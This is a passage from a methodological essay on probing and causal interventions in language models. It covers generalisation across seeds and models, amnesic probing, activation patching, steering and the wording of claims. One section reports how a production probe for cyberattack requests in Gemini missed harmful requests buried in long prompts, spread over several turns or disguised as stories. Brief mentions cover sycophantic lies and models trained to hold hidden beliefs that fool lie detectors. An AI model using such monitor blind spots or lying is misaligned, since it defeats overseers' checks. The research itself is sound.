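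Results on grammar are more encouraging. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 open models. They used 40 datasets, each with one type of error, and tested every probe on all 40. A probe succeeded if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 points, which is a fairly low bar. For probes at the end of the sentence, leaving out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by an average of only 2.2 points. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena.

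### Long inputs and probes in production

Companies that use probes to monitor their products can't choose the data the probes will run on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. The biggest problem was prompt length, because they trained most of the probes on short prompts, while some test prompts contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code around a harmful request.

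| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
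| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. Using only the highest token scores fixes this but produces many false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has far more tokens that could score high. The windowed probe avoids both problems and did almost as well as a probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

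No probe was best on every test. The windowed probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of those disguised as stories. These results come from Gemini, which is not a small open model, but averaging dilutes a local property in any model. A study that averages activations over a text should therefore report scores separately for short and long texts.

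### One released model is a sample of one

Training starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order. Changing the seed, the number that determines these random choices, produces a different network. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. Testing a model on more sentences makes the first kind of claim more precise, but doesn't show how much training runs differ.

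Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times with different seeds, then trained a small neural network on each model's frozen activations to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across the 25 models, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. They measured gender bias as the correlation between the network's bias for each occupation and the actual gender balance of that occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of the variation came from training the small network, but much of it came from differences between the BERT models. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported either almost no bias or a strong one.

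Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for uncertainty from both training runs and test items. Each draw samples runs and items separately, with replacement, and averages the scores of the selected runs on the selected items. The researchers used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. Resampling only the training runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the test items, which were 60 occupations, gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference that seemed clear from resampling runs alone could easily have been chance.

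The main resource for left-to-right models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differ in their starting weights and the order of the training text. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the models' representations stayed similar across runs. They show the spread only as shaded bands in a graph, so other researchers can't use it to put a precise margin of error on a new result.

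The runs had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their answers to individual questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower accuracy, so a study that used only one run could have picked an outlier.

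Many papers report results for several "seeds", but these are seeds for the probe. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, gives accuracies for three such seeds in each model, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.064. These standard deviations measure how much the result varies when the probe is refitted, not how much it would vary if the language model were retrained. For a logistic probe with a penalty, the variation from refitting should be close to zero, because there is only one best fit.

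A few training runs are useful, though their average has a wide margin of error. The 95% margin is 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs with three runs, 1.2 times with five and 0.7 times with ten. If five runs score 89%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 93% (invented figures), the average is 91% with a margin of ±2.0 points. That margin covers only the differences between runs, so the researcher should use the Multi-Bootstrap, with nouns as the test items, to include the uncertainty from the nouns.

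### From small models to larger ones

Most researchers who run small studies hope to learn something about larger models too. The evidence that results carry over is best for simple linguistic properties. Across the five model sizes in PolyPythias, probe scores followed nearly the same path during training, with an average correlation of 0.99. That figure somewhat overstates the similarity because it combines all tasks and checkpoints, so any two models that start near zero, improve with training and do worse on the same tasks will have a high correlation. The largest of these models also has only 410 million parameters.

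Li and Kim's 25 models cover a much wider range, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe on a mixed collection of example sentences from linguistics and tested it on 67 datasets. It succeeded on 9 datasets in the smallest Pythia model, at least 27 in every other model, and 63 in the largest Qwen3 model. Model size was the best predictor of success. If a probe can decode a grammatical distinction in a small model, it can therefore probably be decoded in a larger one, but a failure in a very small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

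Another result from the same study depended on model size. Li and Kim also compared the probe with the model's own probabilities by counting how often each ranked the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. In small models, the probe did worse, by up to 13.4 points. In larger ones, the gap closed, and the probe was sometimes ahead, by up to 6.9 points. Someone who tested only small models could have concluded that probabilities are always the better measure of grammatical knowledge.

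Larger models also do better less reliably on unfamiliar data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a text's writer knows the language. Larger models generally did better on familiar collections of texts, but on new collections the ranking of models changed irregularly from layer to layer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four worked better in more capable models. But the two that used activations did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

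Probe accuracy can vary more with model family than with model size. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the average probe accuracy was 0.92 for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.57 for the larger Gemma-4 E4B. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items, so the difference between Qwen and Llama could be due to chance, but the difference between Qwen and Gemma is too large to explain that way.

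Chat training can also matter more than model size. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes for ordinary truth on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but fell to 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the chat versions. A result from a base model therefore needs a separate check in the chat version.

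A researcher may also be able to transfer the probe itself to another model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted maps between the activations of different models using unlabelled prompts. They used the maps to transfer a sentiment probe and two other directions across 110 pairs of models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. How much transferred depended on the prompts they used to fit the map. This method can save the researcher from labelling data again, but they still have to run the larger model to get its activations.

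### What fits on one graphics card

A researcher with one graphics card can test two families at two sizes each and use several training runs where they exist. For the running example, this could mean 13 networks:

| Model | Training runs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 10 | Variation between training runs |
| Pythia-1B | 1 | A larger model from the same family |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 | A second family at about the same size |
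| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | A larger model from the second family |

Extracting activations from 2,000 short openings takes little time, and downloading the models may take longer. The researcher should choose the layer separately for each model, by cross-validation on the training nouns, since layer 10 of 16 has no exact counterpart in a network with a different depth. Baselines that depend on the model, such as layer 0 and random blocks, also need to be rerun for each model. The plan should specify in advance how to treat Pythia-410M's two outlier runs. The simplest choice is to include them and also report the average without them.

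The report should give separate results for each of the four models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests determine what gets released. An average over four models chosen for convenience, with a margin of error, would suggest more precision than the design can provide. If the result appears in Pythia but not in OLMo 2, the cause could be the training text, the tokenizer or the architecture, and comparing these four models can't show which.

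The new dataset can be just as small. Two hundred openings with a different construction and 200 natural sentences would test whether the probe depends on its original frames, much as Barenholtz tested the probes for places on held-out continents. Anything the study didn't test, such as other languages or models above 7 billion parameters, belongs in the scope statement.

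## What intervening on the model adds

A probe can succeed on new sentences, new training runs and new models even if none of those models uses the information the probe reads. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers respond to only some of what is there. Information about the subject's number can therefore stay in an activation without affecting the next word. Testing whether it has an effect requires intervening on the model.

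### A property the task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for a task and then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on equally many pairs from the full dataset, then probed both for tense on separate sentences. They repeated this with singular subjects and singular objects.

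The table gives probe accuracy in percent for one of their four architectures, a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four architectures, holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

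Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained this architecture on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%). In an artificial task, networks learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random position. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

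The filter for tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The models were also recurrent networks trained for one narrow task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so few properties of language are useless for all its predictions. The relevant question is whether it uses the property for a particular prediction, and at which layer.

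### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from the activations and check whether the model's predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe with weights $w$ responds only to the part of the activation that lies along $w$. The researcher can subtract that part:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, so $w^\top h = 2$ and $\tilde h = (0.8, -0.6)$. Now $w^\top \tilde h = 0$, and the same is true of every other activation, so the probe gives them all the same answer. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, which is why the method repeats the step:

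1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract the directions it uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the result and subtract again, until a new probe scores within one point of always giving the most common label. This loop is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
4. Feed the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure the change in its predictions.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.
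6. Attach a vector that encodes the true label, retrain the output layer and check whether accuracy recovers. If it doesn't, INLP removed more than the property.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

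| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
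| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could decode the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the model was given the part-of-speech label again. This is good evidence that the last step of BERT's prediction depends on something closely tied to parts of speech.

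The result for dependency labels is much weaker. A BERT activation has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as is done during its training, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the activation has. Accuracy was then 4.67%, whether the directions were chosen by INLP or at random.

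BERT may have used the phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them from the middle layers made its predictions somewhat worse when the word was hidden.

Removing a property from an earlier layer raises a different problem because later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. In the running example, erasing number at "cabinet" after layer 10 leaves "keys" intact, so attention in layer 11 can copy the number again.

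### When removal takes out the wrong thing

INLP removes whatever the probe relies on, which may not be the property itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy.

In an invented example, one coordinate of the activation, $z_s$, encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, which the model uses to choose the verb form. Another, $z_n$, encodes the same property of the nearest noun, which the model does not use. The researcher wants to remove $z_n$. In most training sentences, $z_n$ is 3 or −3, $z_s$ is 1 or −1, and their signs are unrelated. In a few sentences, $z_n$ is only 1 or −1 and happens to equal $z_s$.

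A probe that uses only $z_n$ classifies every sentence correctly, and the closest sentence is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also always correct, but its closest sentence is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ away. Training a logistic probe with little or no penalty favours the wider margin, so the probe uses $z_s$ as well. Removing the component along the probe's direction replaces $z_s$ with $(z_s - z_n)/2$. If $z_s = 1$ and $z_n = 3$, $z_s$ becomes −1, which reverses the subject's number. The model then chooses the wrong verb, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the nearest noun.

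Further rounds of INLP can't undo this damage, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activation. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the task's correlation with the unwanted property rose. Eventually the main classifier was guessing at random.

The matched openings offer some protection, because the probe gains little by using one noun's number to predict the other's. Matching helps only with the features the researcher thought to balance.

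### Replacing a property instead of deleting it

Later methods changed the removal step. RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions that carries the linear information. AlterRep starts from the same probes as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries, which changes their prediction from "singular" to "plural", for example. Gradient-based methods train a nonlinear probe and adjust the activation until the probe's prediction changes.

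Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared them in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using BERT and subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. They trained separate validation probes on other sentences, in which the numbers of the subject and the nearest noun were independent. An intervention on the subject's number should do two things:

- It should fully change what the validation probe reads about the subject. This is completeness.
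- It should leave the reading for the nearest noun unchanged. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but "specificity" avoids confusion with the selectivity of control tasks.

If the goal is to turn singular into plural, completeness is the probability $p$ that the validation probe assigns to "plural" after the intervention. If the goal is to delete information about grammatical number, the ideal $p$ is 0.5, and completeness is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and specificity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is high only if both $C$ and $S$ are high. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the setting where that method is most reliable.

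| Method | What it does | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replaces, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replaces, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | deletes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

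INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one answer an average probability of about 83%. RLACE was no better, so the main improvement came from replacing the grammatical number instead of deleting it. Making any of the interventions stronger eventually did more damage to the other noun's number. The gradient-based methods performed best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep performed best in layers 10 to 12.

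The comparison may underrate deletion. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so deleting that information produces activations unlike any that BERT normally computes. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, and Canby and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the low scores.

AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. At most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing verbs from 98.6% to nearly zero. But this effect came from intervening in the last layer, at the position of the missing verb, where the activation has to determine the verb's form. The direction for "plural subject" there may be the direction for "plural verb", so an earlier layer would be a better test of whether the model uses the subject's number.

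*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that HDMI, a newer replacement method, achieved perfect completeness and, in most cases, higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD. The tests used Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, which are closer than BERT to the models in a typical small study.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers can also replace a property by copying it from a real sentence. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. This tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish patching from amnesic probing, which tests the effect of removing information.

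The researcher can also copy only the part of the activation along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v.$$

If patching in a plural sentence makes the model choose "are", the direction seems to be where the model stores number. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it may not be. Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units, which computes

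$$H_1 = x, \quad H_2 = 0, \quad H_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot H_1 + 2\cdot H_2 + 1\cdot H_3 = x.$$

Only $H_3$ passes the input on to the output. $H_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $H_2$ could affect the output but stays at 0 for every input. Suppose the researcher patches from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two irrelevant units. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$, the same result as patching $H_3$, the true location. The patch used the variation in $H_1$ to make $H_2$ nonzero, which never happens in a normal run.

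Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model and expect it to be common inside MLPs. In Pythia-1B, each MLP has 8,192 hidden units but only 2,048 outputs, so at least 6,144 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the output. Many of those dimensions may still vary with the property. A probing study that reads its activations from the residual stream is less likely to have this problem.

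As a check, Makelov and colleagues repeat the patch using only the part of $v$ that affects the MLP's output. If the effect mostly disappears, they call the original result an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the check also rules out correct answers. When they apply it to $H_3$ in the tiny network, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of to 5.

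That calculation depends on Wu and colleagues' choice not to rescale the shortened direction to length 1. They note that the original code does rescale it. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both $H_3$ and the misleading direction. The network is therefore too small for the check to distinguish the two, so this example can't settle the dispute.

Their other objection is stronger. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, the patches inside MLPs changed the model's answer to the intended one in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 normally got 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a measure of average change, which can be large even if few answers change. A study that patches activations should report both the average change and the percentage of answers that change to the intended one.

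### Two pathways to the same output

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use a component because removing it changes nothing. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1.

| Intervention | Output if $X=0$ | Output if $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
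| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either $A$ or $B$ alone has no effect, because the other does the same job. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. Looking for the smallest set of components that reproduces the output doesn't help, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone fit equally well. Patching in the value that $A$ has on the other input, by setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, does show that $A$ can affect the output.

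Language models can have the same kind of redundancy. *The Dead Salmons* cites a "hydra effect", in which removing an important component doesn't change a model's behaviour because other pathways compensate. A null result from ablation (removing a component) therefore shows only that the model can behave the same way without the component on the inputs tested. The intact model may still use it.

Patching can also miss a variable that affects the output. Suppose the output were 1 only if both $A$ and $B$ were 1. Setting $A$ to 0 when $X$ is 1 would then change the output, but setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 would not. Neither test catches both cases, so both are worth running.

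### Steering with a matched random direction

A 2026 experiment shows what a good control adds. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that determines whether a model writes in English or Chinese. One of the models was Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. At each layer, Srivastav collected activations from translated sentence pairs and computed their principal components. The component that best separated the two languages became the direction $d$. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model writes:

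$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $d$ and $\alpha$ is the strength.

Given English prompts, the model normally wrote almost no Chinese. With steering at layer 18 and $\alpha = 5$, 99.4% of the characters it wrote were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal size. Steering away from Chinese reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random direction reduced it only to 86.6%. The model therefore changes language because of something specific to this direction, not because of the size of the disturbance.

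The result doesn't show that the model normally selects its language this way, because a shift of five times the average distance may take the activation well outside its usual range. It also doesn't show that the direction is necessary. Srivastav tested removing the direction while the model was responding in Chinese. Removing it from early and middle layers changed little, but removing it at the last layer lowered the share of Chinese to 17.6%, which Srivastav interprets as the model falling back on English. The direction seems to be one part of a broader representation of language.

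The figure of 99.4% also comes from one favourable combination of layer and strength. Across all the layers and strengths tested for English to Chinese in this model, only 28.8% of outputs were mostly Chinese without heavy repetition. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. It would still have looked better than moderate steering if the study had measured only the share of Chinese characters.

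Some of the larger Qwen models drifted noticeably toward English when Srivastav perturbed them in random directions. A steering effect should therefore be compared with the effect of random directions, not just with the unmodified model.

### The smallest intervention worth adding

In the running example, the researcher can patch one direction at layer 10, the layer already chosen for the probe. For each matched opening, the natural source to copy from is the opening that differs only in the subject's number.

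1. Compute the average activation of the plural training openings minus that of the singular ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This is $v$.
2. For each test opening, replace its value along $v$ with its partner's, using the patching formula above.
3. Let the model finish its run, and record how far the log-odds of "are" over "is" move toward the partner's verb.
4. As a separate test, set the value along $v$ to the average over all training openings, which removes the difference between singular and plural in that direction.

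The difference between the averages is a safer choice for $v$ than the probe's weights. Singular and plural activations don't differ along a dormant direction, so it drops out of the difference, apart from sampling noise. The probe's weights can include dormant directions because those directions help the probe cancel out noise. Copying from a partner also keeps the change within a realistic range and requires no tuning of its strength.

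The patch needs four comparisons. The table shows what a convincing result might look like, with invented figures for the average shift toward the partner's verb.

| Change at layer 10 | Shift in log-odds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation copied from the partner | 4.0 | Largest effect to expect at this position |
| Value along $v$ copied from the partner | 2.6 | The intervention itself |
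| Shift of equal size along 99 random directions | −0.2 to 0.2 | Effect of any disturbance of this size |
| Shift of equal size along directions from shuffled labels | −0.3 to 0.3 | Effect of directions fitted to the same activations |
| Shift of equal size along the direction for the nearest noun's number | 0.4 | Effect of a different decodable property |

The first row helps interpret a null result. If copying the whole activation has no effect, either the model isn't using the subject's number at that position after layer 10, or it can recover that information from elsewhere. In both cases, no single direction could have had an effect. Here, the direction accounts for 65% of the full effect. None of the 99 random directions has as large an effect, so the p-value is 0.01.

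Shuffled labels provide a harder test than random directions. Activations barely vary along most random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, so intervening along them may hardly affect the model. A direction computed from real activations with shuffled labels is more likely to affect it. The researcher should shuffle labels by noun, as for the probe.

The report should also include how often the preferred verb changed and how much the same shifts raised the model's loss on ordinary text. With 99 random directions, the main comparison requires about 40,000 very short runs, which should take only minutes on a graphics card, though writing and checking the code will take longer.

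Wang and colleagues offer a check that takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. They compute the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, which is the direction where a tiny change would affect the loss most. They then measure what share of the squared gradient lies in the probe's directions. In a 2,048-dimensional activation, a random direction would capture about 0.05% on average, so a probe direction that captured 0.4% (an invented figure) would capture eight times as much. They also subtract the result for a control task, on a log scale. In Pythia-1B, the real probe's directions scored higher than the control's in 90% of measurements from training step 64 onward. This check can help a researcher decide which layers to patch, but it can't replace patching, because a gradient predicts only the effect of very small changes and a change in loss doesn't show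 which words became more likely.

A small study doesn't always need an intervention. The researcher should leave it out and claim only decodability in any of these cases:

- The study asks only whether a detector can read the property, as with a monitor for harmful requests.
- The model can't do the task that would reveal the property's use. Pythia-1B chooses verbs well, but a much smaller model might be close to chance.
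- No matched pairs exist, so copying an activation would change many other things at once.
- There is no time for the controls. A shift of 2.6 with nothing to compare it with could come from any disturbance of that size.
- No particular output should change. A probe for how common a token is, for example, has no equivalent of "is" and "are" to compare.

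## Wording a conclusion to match its evidence

Suppose the researcher leaves out the intervention and has only the probe's 91% accuracy. Researchers often report such a result as "The model encodes the subject's number", but many readers would take that to mean that the model uses the number to choose a verb, which the study didn't test.

### Three rungs of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models in a position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be an activation at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

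On the first rung, a probe can show that the activation predicts refusal, meaning that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. The researcher can then say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

On the second rung, the researcher compares $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where $do$ means setting the activation to $\tilde h$ and letting the rest of the model run normally. If the model then refuses more often, the researcher can say that intervening on this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

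A third-rung question is about a single run, and its answer applies only to that run. For example, after a model complies with a particular harmful request, the researcher might ask whether it would have refused if the activation had been different.

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't justify a stronger one. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and influence the activation and the refusal by separate routes. A probe on the activation would then predict refusal well, but changing the activation wouldn't affect refusal.

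Probing belongs on the first rung, however high the score, because it shows only an association. Better baselines, new data and more models make that association more certain, but they don't move the result to the second rung. Patching, steering and amnesic probing are on the second rung.

The third rung is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable for now, partly because the researcher must specify what stays fixed. They also list as an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual test. In the running example, rerunning one patched opening shows which verb the model would have preferred with that activation. But the phrase "the mechanism" implies that no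 other change would have had the same effect, which the rerun doesn't show.

### An audit of 185 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. They compared the rung of the method behind each claim with the rung of its wording. They counted "is decodable from" as first-rung wording, "causally affects" as second and "encodes" as third.

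Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded above their method's rung. In 41.1% the gap was one rung, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". In 12.4% it was two rungs, typically a probing result reported with "encodes". The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it from the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the wording's rung, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for one model to 66% for another. Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%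 when it worked from a fixed prompt, which is below the original figure's 95% interval of 44% to 63%. That interval accounts only for the choice of papers.

The result also depends on the coding rules. Ignoring gaps that came only from conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowers the share to 47.0%. None of the methods in the sample reached the third rung, so every claim with "encodes", "represents" or "computes" counted as a gap, however good its evidence, and the audit largely measures how common those words are.

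The two-rung gaps matter most for probing. Only 36 claims rested on first-rung methods, but 23 of them had third-rung wording.

Joshi and colleagues say their audit shouldn't be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They use one paper's wording as an example of overstatement, though several groups had replicated its results.

### What "encodes" and "represents" mean

Even Joshi and colleagues, whose paper is about careful wording, treat "encodes" in three ways. Their codebook puts it on the third rung, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. In another appendix, they write that a property is encoded only if the model uses it, and propose an intervention to test this. Readers of an ordinary abstract therefore can't know which meaning a researcher has in mind.

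In the weakest sense, "encodes" means "contains information about". Pimentel and colleagues' reasoning implies that nearly every layer encodes nearly every property of its input in this sense, so the claim is true but trivial. A probe alone can't establish the claim in any stronger sense.

Philosophers have tried to say what else is needed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

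1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

A probe tests only the first of Yetman's four conditions for representation, that a state carries information about something. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. A traveller's behaviour depends on the streets but not on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman doesn't say whether all four conditions are necessary, so a study that establishes only the first hasn't shown that a representation is absent. Yetman argues that language models have representations and that interventions can help identify them.

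Neuroscientists had the same dispute earlier. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that a widely held principle, which they call the decoder's dictum, is false. According to the dictum, if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the activity represents.

The main defence of these words is that specialists know how to read them. In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "encodes" is often informal for "is decodable from". A science can also make progress before its vocabulary is settled. Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. The scientists read short descriptions of brain activity and were generally unsure whether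 to call the activity a representation. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept needs reform or elimination. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) replies that this conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

In probing studies, the noun "representation" is mostly harmless, because a phrase like "the layer-10 representation" implies nothing about grammar. The verb "represents" causes more trouble, because "the model represents subject number" can mean either that a probe can decode the number or that the model uses it, and those claims need different experiments. "Is decodable" is usually the better choice because it easily avoids the ambiguity. A researcher who prefers "encodes" should define it where it first appears, including in the abstract.

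### Choosing a verb

The table largely follows Joshi and colleagues' codebook, but puts "encodes" and similar verbs in a separate row.

| Rung | Typical evidence | Suitable wording | Running example |
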